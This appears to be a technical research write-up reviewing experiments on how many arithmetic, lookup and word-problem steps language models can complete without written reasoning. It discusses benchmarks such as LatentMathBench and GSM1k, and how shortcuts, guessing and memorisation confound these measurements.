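Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, directly compared nesting depth with length. They gave ChatGPT-5 Instant, the version of GPT-5 without an extended thinking phase, ten expressions made of single digits and the four basic operations. Five were long and shallow, each made of 50 small expressions added together, with brackets nested at most two deep. The other five were single expressions with brackets nested up to seven deep. The model got all five shallow expressions right and two of the five deep ones. The thinking version of ChatGPT-5 solved them all, taking three to four minutes each.

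Schulz and colleagues take this as a sign that large models struggle with depth and not with length. Their printed examples partly support this, since the deep one has fewer operations (125) than the shallow one (193). But the deep one also involves fractions that are far more awkward. Its answer is 892,410,719/448,320,600, while the shallow one's is 707,449/1,260. Adding the shallow expression's 50 terms in pairs takes six levels, and the two levels inside the brackets bring the total to eight, compared with seven for the deep expression. The shallow expression is therefore shallower only if the model can combine the 50 terms in fewer steps.

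Ten expressions is also a very small sample. If both kinds were equally hard and the model got seven of the ten right, a split as uneven as five of one kind and two of the other would occur by chance about one time in six. Schulz and colleagues themselves call the finding anecdotal.

The bigger problem for counting latent operations is that they don't describe any step to stop the model from writing out its working. Without written working, five correct answers out of five on expressions with nearly 200 operations would be far above the other counts for models of that period. ChatGPT-5 Instant most likely wrote some steps, in which case neither score measures what it can do in one forward pass.

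### Which counts can be compared

| Task | Model | Criterion | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated lookup in a list of 30 | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | better than guessing | about 6 lookups |
| Alternating + and ×, small numbers | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | fairly good accuracy | 5 operations |
| Plain sum | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | learned the task | about 50 numbers, no limit found |
| Nested functions adding 1 to 3 | Qwen2.5 32B | 80% right | depth 3 |
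| Nested functions adding 1 to 3 | Qwen3 14B, Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B | 80% right | depth 2 |
| Nested functions adding 1 to 3 | seven other open models | 80% right | depth 1 |
| Mixed arithmetic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% right | about 5.2 operations |
| Mixed arithmetic | GPT-5.2 | 50% right | about 3.8 operations |
| Brackets up to seven deep | ChatGPT-5 Instant | share right | 2 of 5, steps probably written |

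The rows for nested functions can be compared with one another, and so can the two for mixed arithmetic, because the models in each group faced the same problems under the same criterion. Comparisons between tasks are much weaker, even when the numbers are close. Qwen2.5 32B's depth of three is for adding tiny numbers at an 80% threshold, while GPT-5.2's 3.8 operations is for a mixture that includes multiplication and division, at a 50% threshold.

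Comparing GPT-3.5's five operations with Claude Opus 4.5's 5.2 is the most misleading comparison, because it suggests almost no progress between the two models. GPT-3.5 completed five operations after training on 1,200 examples, with small numbers and a loose criterion. With the same prompt and no special training for either model, Opus 4.5 answered Greenblatt's expressions correctly seven times as often as GPT-3.5.

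## How far can models follow chains of variable assignments?

GPT-6 Astra can follow ten lookups in a row without a mistake in a direct answer. It does make mistakes when the steps also involve arithmetic, but its 50% length is still three to four times that of the next-best OpenAI model. Large open-weight models from 2025 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers when they had to look each one up first, even though that task looks easier. These tests require rather different things of a network, though people tend to group them together because they all involve attaching names to numbers and then asking for a value.

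### Three tasks that look alike

The simplest task is reference following, as in "a = 7, c = a, d = c, what is d?" It requires no arithmetic, and the answer is always a number already in the prompt. The network only has to find the right assignment, then the one it refers to, and so on until it reaches the number.

In a chain with one running value, such as "x = 7, x = x + 5, x = x × 2, x = x − 9", finding the right line is easy because each line changes the result of the line before it. The network has to store only one number but must calculate a new one at every step.

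When several variables depend on each other, the network has to track the current value of every variable, since a later line may use any of them, and it must not confuse that value with an older one. In the sample prompt of LatentMathBench, nine of the twenty lines give d a new value, and one line uses a value of b set thirteen lines earlier.

| Task | What the network must keep track of | Steps in a row for n lines, in the obvious order |
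|---|---|---|
| Reference following | which variable copies which | up to n |
| One running value | one number | n |
| Several interdependent variables | the latest value of each variable | usually fewer than n, because some lines don't depend on each other |

A network can sometimes use fewer steps than this. Suppose h copies g, g copies f, and so on down to a, which is 7, so that h is eight hops from its value. The network can first work out, for all the variables at once, what each one's source copies, which links h directly to f. A second round links h to d, and a third links it to the 7. Each round doubles the length of the jump, so ten hops need only four rounds.

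The same trick works when the steps that update a single value combine into a simple rule, as in the rock pile story. With several variables, the combined rule for a few lines has to give each variable's new value in terms of all the old ones, and it soon becomes unwieldy. A network that handles chains with several variables well is therefore more likely to be doing the steps in order.

### Following references

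Variable tracking is a common format for testing reference following. In an example from *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025), DDDDD is 13075, FFFFF is 19367, ZZZZZ copies FFFFF and YYYYY copies DDDDD. The model has to list every variable whose value is 13075. Experimenters can add hops or separate chains, and they pad the text to as many as 16,000 tokens with sentences like "The grass is green". This mostly tests whether a model can find a few relevant lines in a long text. It is a poor test of a single forward pass because the answer is a list, so once the model has written DDDDD, it can use that name to look for YYYYY.

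Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, asked for a single digit instead. Their programs have 16 assignments, each setting a letter to a digit or to another letter's value, and a last line naming the letter whose value the model must give. Reaching the digit takes one to four hops. The programs also contain chains that don't lead to the answer, some of which branch off the one that does. They trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 such programs, and it got over 99.9% of new ones right.

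Before that, the model's accuracy stayed at 56% for a long stretch of training. It reached this score without really following chains, by answering with the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This often worked because the program generator favored long chains, which tend to start near the top. Accuracy in this phase was higher on programs with more hops, whereas a model that follows references would be expected to do worse on them. Even the finished model still answered with the first-line number on some programs and used its general method where that failed. A model can therefore score well above chance on reference following mostly because of where the generator puts the answers.

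The best evidence for frontier models comes from n-hop lookup, a test in which the answer is up to ten lookups away. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports scores of 63% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on 1,000 problems. The models had different prompts and sampling settings, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain the 37-point gap.

GPT-5.5's 63% is an average over problems with different numbers of hops, so it doesn't give a 50% length. If the problems were spread evenly from one to ten hops, a model that was always right up to six hops and always wrong beyond that would score 60%. A model that got each hop right 91.5% of the time, with independent errors, would score 63%, and its 50% length would be about eight hops. So if the problems were spread evenly, GPT-5.5 could probably follow six to eight hops, or fewer if some of its correct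 answers were guesses.

Astra's perfect score gives only a lower bound on how long a chain it can follow, because the test stops at ten hops. With about 100 problems at that length, no mistakes would mean that its true error rate there is probably below 3%. Astra got only 20% on "hash", another test that the same post lists among the tasks that need serial reasoning.

### Adding up numbers that the model must look up

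The running sums come from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. The model then gets a list of words and must add their numbers. In their sample dictionary, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so those two words add up to 57.

Much of the paper concerns conversations with many turns, in which the model writes down the total after each turn and continues from there. In the single-turn test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. The models included Qwen3 32B, Gemma3 27B and two much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. When asked for direct answers, none got past six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four.

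With reasoning text, the numbers were of another order:

| Model, with reasoning text | Words added up in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |

The six-word limit doesn't show how many serial steps a model can do, because a network can look up all the words at the same time and then add their numbers in one sum. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in theory do this at a fixed depth for a list of any length, so the test may stop being useful once models learn the method. GPT-3.5 learned to add about 50 numbers at once, but only with fine-tuning. The models of 2025 had enough layers for the task but apparently hadn't learned to use them for it.

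The models had difficulty combining operations. They were nearly perfect when a turn required only a lookup or only the sum of two given numbers. They did somewhat worse when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and worse still when they had to look up the number first.

Random mistakes don't seem to explain it either. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B answer the same question many times, with two words per turn, and took the most common answer. If the mistakes had been random, the most common answer should usually have been the right total, but accuracy rose only slightly. The model probably made many of the same mistakes each time.

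Some failures are about format. Qwen3 models sometimes wrote a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", between the tags meant for the answer alone. Sinha and colleagues counted this as an error, which is reasonable in a test of direct answers. But a low score for these models therefore partly reflects a tendency to write out working where the prompt forbids it, and we can't tell what they would have scored otherwise.

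The same group replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices and addition with matrix multiplication, to get a task that a network can't flatten so easily. In their sample dictionary, "drive" has the rows (−3, 9) and (1, −3), and "alone" has the rows (6, 3) and (5, −5). The top left entry of the product is −3 × 6 + 9 × 5 = 27, and the whole product has the rows (27, −54) and (−9, 18).

No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning text. The product takes eight multiplications and four additions, but the multiplications don't depend on one another, and neither do the additions, so the longest chain of dependent steps is only three, counting the lookup. All four entries also have to be right. If errors in the entries are independent, a model needs about 95% accuracy on each to get the whole product right 80% of the time. The models seem to have failed because of how much they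 had to do at once. Since none of them could compute a single product, the experiment can't show how many they could chain.

### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench, which Maarten Baert published in 2026, tests models on several variables that depend on each other. Each assignment in its prompts ends with a comment, which gives the network a few extra token positions for the new value.

Baert suppressed reasoning with Subramani's prompt, and Astra never used reasoning tokens. The other OpenAI models, except GPT-5, had a setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-5's result is a little less reliable because discarding its answers that involved reasoning may have left easier problems.

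Astra's 50% length was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and about seven times that of GPT-4. Sol's was therefore only about 1.75 times GPT-4's. By this measure, OpenAI's models improved less from GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to Sol (2026) than from Sol to Astra.

Ratios don't determine the absolute number of operations. If Sol's 50% length were four or five operations, roughly what GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 manage on mixed arithmetic, Astra's would be 16 to 20. These figures are only illustrative, because LatentMathBench uses smaller numbers and gives the network extra columns after every line.

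The sample prompt starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and the model has to give the value of d. All twenty lines appear below with their values, where // means dividing and rounding down. An asterisk marks the longest path to the answer, and a plus sign marks other lines that the answer depends on.

```
 1  b = b - d     9 - 3  = 6   *
 2  d = a + 1     8 + 1  = 9   +
 3  b = b - c     6 - 2  = 4   *
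 4  c = d - b     9 - 4  = 5   *
 5  d = d // a    9 // 8 = 1
 6  d = c + d     5 + 1  = 6
 7  c = c // b    5 // 4 = 1   *
 8  c = b - c     4 - 1  = 3   *
 9  c = b + c     4 + 3  = 7   *
10  d = a - d     8 - 6  = 2
11  d = b + d     4 + 2  = 6
12  a = b // 3    4 // 3 = 1
13  d = d - a     6 - 1  = 5
14  a = d + b     5 + 4  = 9
15  a = a // d    9 // 5 = 1
16  d = b - 2     4 - 2  = 2   +
17  b = a + c     1 + 7  = 8
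18  a = c - 3     7 - 3  = 4   *
19  d = d + 3     2 + 3  = 5   +
20  d = a + d     4 + 5  = 9   *
```

The nine unmarked lines do not affect the answer. For example, lines 10, 11 and 13 compute a value of d that line 16 overwrites.

Putting the question at the top of the prompt would prevent only some of this wasted work. At line 10, the network would have read that the question is about d, but not that line 16 discards the current value. It could avoid the unnecessary calculation only by delaying it until it had read more.

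A network could reach the answer in fewer steps than the eight operations on the path. Of the eleven relevant lines, only line 7 does anything other than add or subtract. If b is the value after line 3 and q is the result of line 7, the remaining lines simplify to 3b − q − 2, or 12 − 1 − 2 = 9. A network that could find this formula would need only a sum, a division and another sum. But the lines differ in every prompt, so the network would have to find a new formula each time, which seems less likely than simply updating the variables.

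Guessing has a limited effect on accuracy. All the values in the sample are between 1 and 9, so a blind guess would be right about one time in nine. A model that scored 50% by solving some problems and guessing blindly on the rest would have solved about 44%.

A more serious problem is that Astra appeared to take shortcuts on long one-variable chains, which led Baert to redesign the test. Rounded division makes these shortcuts possible because it can give the same result for many different inputs. For example, if x is a single digit, "x = x // 6" gives 0 or 1 regardless of the earlier steps.

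The operators in the two new versions don't lose information in this way. XOR, for example, writes a 1 wherever the binary digits of two numbers differ. In binary, 6 is 110 and 3 is 011, so 6 XOR 3 is 101, or 5. Applying XOR with 3 again turns the 5 back into 6. Swaps can also be undone, as can adding or subtracting a fixed number. A model therefore can't determine the value after such a step without the value before it.

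The new operators don't remove every shortcut. Adding, subtracting or XORing a number switches the result between odd and even only if that number is odd. For a one-variable chain, a network could therefore work out whether the answer is odd by counting the odd numbers in any order. This would roughly double its chance of guessing the answer but wouldn't be enough to determine it.

Astra's lead shrank from fourfold to about threefold on the new versions. Shortcuts in the original may explain the difference, but Astra may instead have a larger advantage when some of the work can be done in parallel. Baert considers the one-variable XOR version the best test of purely serial calculation and describes the original four-variable version as a mixture of serial and parallel work. In the XOR version, every line depends on the one before, so the number of listed steps equals the dependent depth.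 In the original, the two can differ by a factor of two or more, as they do in the sample.

### Why the order of the lines matters

LatentMathBench always gives the earliest steps first. In "x = 3, y = x + 5, z = y × 2", the columns over the second assignment can compute 8, and those over the third can compute 16. If the assignments come in the opposite order, "z = y × 2, y = x + 5, x = 3", no column can compute 8 or 16 until the 3 appears at the end. The last few columns then have to fetch both operations from the earlier assignments and carry them out.

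In an ordinary transformer, the order of the assignments doesn't change the number of layers available, because even in the favorable order each step needs a higher layer than the one before. The favorable order is easier because each step has its own columns and the information it needs is nearby. In the opposite order, the network could still do some work as it reads, by representing z first as 2y and then as 2x + 10, but it would have to carry a formula from line to line instead of a number.

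Line order would matter far more in a looped transformer whose early loops can use the results of late loops from previous positions. Each line could then start from the finished result of the line before it, with no fixed limit on the length of the chain. Baert designed the test so that such a network could do this. Astra apparently isn't built that way. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, it loops within each token and passes nothing between positions beyond what ordinary transformers pass.

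The clearest experiment on line order used a small model. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on chains of one to five additions and subtractions. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22 and always fit in one token. When the lines were in order of calculation, the model solved 100% of new problems. It also solved 99% of six-step chains and nearly 90% of seven-step chains, though both were longer than any in its training.

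This model computed as it read, passing a running value from each line to the next. Each step took up six tokens, and when Lin and colleagues stopped every column from attending further back than that, the model lost this ability completely. Accuracy recovered quickly once columns could attend to the previous step. The model didn't need to search for variables because the one it needed was always in the line before.

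They then trained the same kind of model on shuffled lines. It still solved all two-step problems, but did much worse on longer ones:

| Order of lines in the test | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calculation | 87% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| Reversed | 81% | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Random | 83% | 53% | 37% | 23% |

The order of the lines in the test made only a small difference. Even with the lines in the easiest order, the model trained on shuffled lines got 43% at five steps, while the model trained on ordered lines got 100%. Shuffling the lines during training lowered accuracy because the model never learned to calculate line by line.

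The model had learned to add and subtract the printed numbers without working out the value of each variable. For "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b", this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. The method fails when a line subtracts a variable, as in "b = 3 − a", because every number that went into a then changes sign. On five-step problems in the easiest order, the model got 92% right if no line subtracted a variable, 20% if one did, and about 4% if two did, which is no better than guessing among 23 values. About a third of the five-step problems subtract no variable, and these rates imply that such problems accounted for roughly three-quarters of its correct answers.

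Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B three-step problems in all three orders and asked for direct answers. GPT-4o got nearly all of them right when no line subtracted a variable, but only about 30% when two lines did, whatever the order. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. Its success at nine steps therefore mostly shows that it can add a list of numbers.

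LatentMathBench is fairly safe from this shortcut. On the longest path in the sample, lines 4 and 8 subtract the path's previous result and line 7 divides, so adding up the printed numbers with their printed signs wouldn't give the answer.

The effect of order on large models is less certain. Lin and colleagues found it small compared with the effect of subtracted variables, but three steps may be too few for it to show, because a model that can do three steps in its last few columns doesn't need to start early. They didn't test longer problems in different orders because the models already did too badly at four steps. Astra wouldn't have that difficulty, so a simple experiment would be to compare its accuracy on the same chain of ten or fifteen steps in both orders.

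The nearest evidence so far comes from Subramani's questions, which put the starting point last. One asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. The network can't begin until it reaches the flag at the end, and it must then work out the country, the drink, the grain and the physicist, in that order. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. Astra can apparently complete about four steps in the unfavorable order, unless the words "brew" and "red disc" are enough to suggest the grain directly.

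Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four to five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two to three. Astra's lead is therefore a little under twofold, compared with three- to fourfold on LatentMathBench. Line order may explain part of the difference, if Astra is better than Sol at computing while it reads. But these questions also require recalling facts, and a model that doesn't know which inventor an airport is named after will fail however many steps it can chain.

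## How many steps of a grade-school word problem can models do without reasoning text?

Without reasoning text, GPT-6 Astra solves 97% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM1k test, and the earlier GPT-5.5 solves 84%. These problems take roughly two to eight steps. Nobody seems to have published either model's accuracy by number of steps, so these scores don't show how many steps each model can do with 50% accuracy. The closest breakdown is for models from 2022.

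### GSM8K and GSM1k

Most research on word problems uses GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. A few problems are faulty. When workers solved a sample of the dataset again, they disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of the problems.

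GSM8K is public, so a model may have seen the test questions in training. This is especially worrying for direct answers, because a model that has memorized the final number can give it without working through the problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) therefore introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The team matched it to GSM8K in estimated number of steps and in the size of the answers. They also showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and asked them to pick the new one. People were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

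In tests with reasoning text, the worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, probably in part because they had memorized some of GSM8K. The frontier models of 2024 did about equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, so the models of 2026 may have been trained on it too.

### Written steps and dependent depth

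One of the problems that Cobbe and colleagues print is about a kennel with 3 German Shepherds and 2 Bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a Bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The written solution has four steps:

```
3 × 5 = 15  ──┐
              ├──>  15 + 6 = 21  ──>  21 × 7 = 147
2 × 3 = 6   ──┘
```

The first two steps don't depend on each other, so the dependent depth is three. The model has to supply the 7, which doesn't appear in the problem.

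A written solution can also have fewer steps than the problem has operations. In another problem, Cindy carries a math book and a science book that weigh 2 pounds each, a French book that weighs 4 pounds, an English book that weighs 3 pounds and a history book that weighs twice as much as the English one. The solution finds the total weight in three steps: 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 17. The last step contains three additions, so there are five operations in all. Four of them must happen in sequence if the network adds from left to right, or three if it adds in pairs.

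Zhang and colleagues estimated the number of steps by counting the marked calculations in each solution, so Cindy's problem would count as three. They call the estimate rough and warn that the number of steps doesn't necessarily match the difficulty. A table of accuracy by number of steps would not show accuracy by dependent depth, because measuring depth requires drawing the graph for every problem.

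### Direct answers from 2021 to 2026

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K. It got 20.6% of test problems right when it wrote out a solution, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison without special training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved examples in the prompt, either with the answers alone or with the reasoning written out. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) reported the figures for GPT-4 in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, using five examples.

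| Model | Test | Direct answer | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | GSM8K | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 44% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | GSM1k | 84% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | GSM1k | 97% | |

The last two rows come from the experiments behind Astra's time-horizon estimate. GPT-5.5's direct answers are about as accurate as GPT-4's written solutions, though the tests differed. Small differences in this table mean little, because the prompts differ. Deng and colleagues measured only 3% for direct answers from GPT-3.5, far below Wei and colleagues' result for GPT-3. The most likely reason is a difference in prompt or answer format.

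Astra got about 36 of GSM1k's 1,205 problems wrong. If GSM1k had the same share of faulty problems as GSM8K, about 20 would be faulty, so Astra may be close to the highest possible score.

### Accuracy by number of steps

GPT-5.5's 84% score is consistent with very different limits on the number of steps. If 16% of the problems have more than five steps (the real share may differ), a model that always solved problems of up to five steps and always failed on longer ones would score 84%. If every problem instead had four steps, a model that made independent mistakes on 4.3% of steps would also score 84%, and it would solve about half of 16-step problems.

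Astra's score is more informative than GPT-5.5's because Astra failed only 3% of the problems. If one problem in ten has six or more steps, Astra must have solved at least 70% of those. GPT-5.5 made enough errors that it could have failed all of them.

The closest published breakdown is for MAWPS, an older collection of word problems that Wei and colleagues divided into four parts, including SingleOp, which has only one-step problems, and MultiArith, which has problems with several steps.

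| Model | One step, direct | Several steps, direct | Several steps, with reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
| Codex | 93.1% | 44.0% | 96.2% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% |

The same three models got 83% to 94% of direct answers right on the other two parts, which Wei and colleagues describe as easy problems of one or two steps. The problem length at which their accuracy fell to 50% was therefore probably only two or three steps.

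The drop is too large to come from independent mistakes at each step. If PaLM got each step right 94.1% of the time, a problem would need about 14 steps to bring its accuracy down to 42%, and MultiArith problems are much shorter than that. PaLM also solved nearly all of them when it wrote out its reasoning, so it had the necessary knowledge. But writing out the reasoning helps with understanding a problem as well as with calculating, and these scores don't show how much each contributes.

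### Training models to leave out the steps

A model may have enough layers for a problem and still not have learned to use them. Deng and colleagues tested this by first training models to write out the steps, and then removing the steps from the training examples a little at a time. If x is the problem, z(1) to z(m) are the tokens of the written steps and y is the answer, training at each stage minimizes

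−log P(z(s + 1), …, z(m), y | x)

where s is the number of tokens removed so far. With s = 0 the model learns to write the full solution, and with s = m it learns to answer directly.

The training data was 378,000 GSM8K-style problems, with steps typically about 20 tokens long. The schedule removed eight more tokens in each pass through the data, so all the steps were gone during the fifth pass. Training then continued on direct answers.

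Training was unstable because each removal suddenly changed what the model had to produce. Deng and colleagues dealt with this partly by removing extra tokens ahead of schedule in about 2% of cases, to give the model some practice at the next stage. They also had to remove the steps from the beginning, since removing them from the end worked much worse in a test on multiplication. They suspect that a network can spread the early steps over the columns of the problem, whereas the late steps depend on the early ones and have only a few columns left before the answer.

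| Model | Trained on answers alone | Steps removed in stages | Trained to write the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The first two columns show direct answers on GSM8K from networks with the same number of layers. GPT-2 Small's score more than doubled, so 13% was not the most that its 12 layers allow. Mistral 7B scored higher than GPT-4 did with direct answers, though GPT-4 had no such training. Phi-3's three-point gain could be partly chance on a test of 1,300 problems. These results are also not broken down by number of steps, so the models may have learned to solve longer problems, or just more of the short ones.

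GPT-2 Small, trained with the same method, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. It wrote the product one digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so the result doesn't measure what the model can do in one forward pass.

The method of removing steps in stages replaced a more complicated one from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The earlier method trains one model to write out the steps and another to predict the first model's internal vectors from the problem alone. GPT-2 Small reached 20% accuracy this way, and GPT-2 Medium reached 22%.

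Later methods mostly give the model additional hidden steps. Coconut and CODI, two methods that *SIM-CoT* (2025) builds on, run the network several times before answering and pass vectors instead of words from one run to the next. *SIM-CoT* adds a training signal for each hidden step, which makes training more stable. The extra runs carry results from the last layer back to the first, as written steps do, so a high score from such a model would be weak evidence of how many operations fit into one forward pass.

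### Word problems with a set number of operations

A generator can produce word problems of any chosen length. The best-known one is iGSM, from *Physics of Language Models* by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024). It draws a random dependency graph, then describes it in English with one sentence per quantity, in random order. All arithmetic is modulo 23 so that large numbers don't add difficulty.

One example asks how many backpacks Central High has. The text gives 17 daypacks for each dance studio and 13 messenger backpacks for each film studio. The other quantities follow from these:

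```
film studios at Central High      17 + 13 = 7
13 plus the film studios          13 + 7  = 20
daypacks per film studio          12 + 20 = 9
backpacks per film studio         9 + 13  = 22
backpacks at Central High         7 × 22  = 16
```

The generator counts seven operations, but two of these are reading off the 17 and the 13, so only five are arithmetic. In the order shown, each arithmetic operation needs the result of the one before, so the dependent depth is five. The text doesn't state the last two operations. The model has to count both daypacks and messenger backpacks as backpacks, and multiply the number of studios by the number of backpacks in each. Two of the six sentences describe another school and don't affect the answer.

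The models that Ye and colleagues trained write out full solutions, so their accuracy on iGSM doesn't measure direct answering. However, before the model had written anything, a simple classifier could predict which quantities the solution would need from the activations at the end of the question, with an accuracy of roughly 95% or more. In a 20-layer model, the early layers identified quantities close to the question in the dependency graph, and later layers identified those up to eight links away. The model apparently plans its solution by following the references backwards. This latent chain of lookups determines which quantities to calculate, but not their values.

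The generator keeps the whole calculation behind each problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how a program can use this to check a model's written steps. An experimenter could also use the calculation to work out each problem's dependent depth and then ask a model for the answer alone, but nobody seems to have published such a test of a frontier model. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made a version of the problems with symbols in place of English and limited the graph depth to four. Their sample answer includes written steps, so their scores may not be direct-answer results.

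*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) introduced the GSM Arithmetic Benchmark, which has 100 problems for each combination of operation count (two to six) and number length (three to six digits). Here too, none of the published scores are for direct answers. Some models ran with their internal thinking turned off, but they were still prompted to write out their reasoning or a program.

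Even if models answered directly, this benchmark would be a poor test of chain length. Its problems come from balanced trees, and a balanced tree with six operations has a depth of only three, one more than a tree with two. The longer problems would mostly test how many operations a network can do in parallel. They also have large numbers, and the product of two six-digit numbers is too long for a single token.

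### Reading the problem

In the rock-pile stories that GPT-3.5 solved, each sentence gave one operation, in the right order. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model must also decide which numbers matter, what to do with them and in what order, and it may have to add a fact such as the number of days in a week. A model that fails at any of this may still be able to chain the operations.

In the kennel problem, for example, a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters wrote 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21, and answered 56. Its arithmetic was right, but it had worked out the food for only one dog of each breed. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and found that 20 came from misunderstanding the problem, 18 from leaving out a step, and seven from other errors. Both models could write out their reasoning. Models that answer directly presumably misread problems at least as often.

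Wei and colleagues also had LaMDA 137B write only an equation before its answer. Its score rose from 43% to 50% on MAWPS but fell from 6.5% to 5.4% on GSM8K. They conclude that the wording of GSM8K problems is too hard for the model to turn directly into an equation. That is plausible, although a model may still fail to evaluate a correct equation in one step.

The paper's example shows both kinds of error. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes, and the question asks for his total. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. This expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, but the model gave 6.

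Reading the problem probably uses some of the network's layers too. To double the weight of Cindy's English book, the network must first find that weight in the text, so a word problem of depth three may need more layers than a bare expression of depth three. The models that added dictionary values also did worse when they had to look up a number before adding it.

Word problems are easier than bare arithmetic in one respect, since their numbers are usually small and their answers are positive whole numbers. This may be why GPT-5.5 scores 84% on GSM1k, whose problems take up to about eight steps, while GPT-5.2's accuracy on mixed arithmetic fell to 50% at only 3.8 operations. Other possible reasons are that the models differ and that many GSM1k problems are short.

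Experimenters could separate reading from chaining by posing each problem twice, once in words and once as a bare expression. The kennel problem would become (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7. A model that solves the expression but not the story has trouble with reading, and one that fails on both has trouble with the arithmetic or the length of the chain. GPT-5.5 got about 190 of the GSM1k problems wrong, enough for a useful comparison. It also got all 500 questions right on a separate arithmetic test, so reading may well account for many of its GSM1k errors, unless the arithmetic questions were much shorter.

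## How can a completed chain be told apart from a shortcut or a memorized sub-result?

A correct direct answer to a ten-step problem is good evidence of ten latent operations only if the model had no easier way to reach it. The model may have guessed a common answer, skipped steps that didn't affect the result, rearranged the calculation so that fewer steps depend on one another, or remembered the value of part of it. A problem designed to block one of these can still allow another.

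### Guessing

If a model solves a share s of the problems and makes its best guess on the rest, its expected accuracy is

p = c + (1 − c) × s

where c is the guessing floor. To recover s from a score, an experimenter computes (p − c) / (1 − c). Nanda (2026), in *nocot-bench*, builds this correction into a single score for direct answers, which covers 284 models and 19 kinds of task.

One task gives a starting number and a list of steps such as "if it is bigger than 10, subtract 9; otherwise double it", and keeps the running value between 1 and 20. On problems of six to eight steps, a model can score 28.6% (four of the 14 problems) without working through the steps, compared with the 5% expected from picking at random among 20 answers. A model that scored 50% on these problems would therefore have solved only about 30% of them by working through the steps.

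A floor calculated from only 14 problems is probably too high. Even if all 20 answers were equally likely, the most common one would usually appear two or three times by chance, and a model couldn't predict which one it would be. It is better to calculate the floor from thousands of generated problems, or to balance the test so that every answer occurs equally often.

Filtering the problems can also raise the accuracy a model can reach by guessing. When GPT-3.5 looked up values in a list of six numbers, a blind guess had one chance in six. But the experimenters left out chains that return to their starting number, so a model could rule out one number by learning this and another by doing the first lookup. A comment on *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* points out that this raises the chance of a correct guess to one in four. GPT-3.5's 60% accuracy on two lookups would then mean that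 it solved about 47% of the problems without guessing. With a list of 30 numbers, ruling out two raises the chance only from 3.3% to 3.6%.

### Steps that make no difference

The value of ((3 + 8) × 7 − 5) × 0 + 6 is 6 whatever the brackets evaluate to, because multiplying by zero discards the earlier result. Remainders and rounded division also discard some information about earlier steps, though less obviously.

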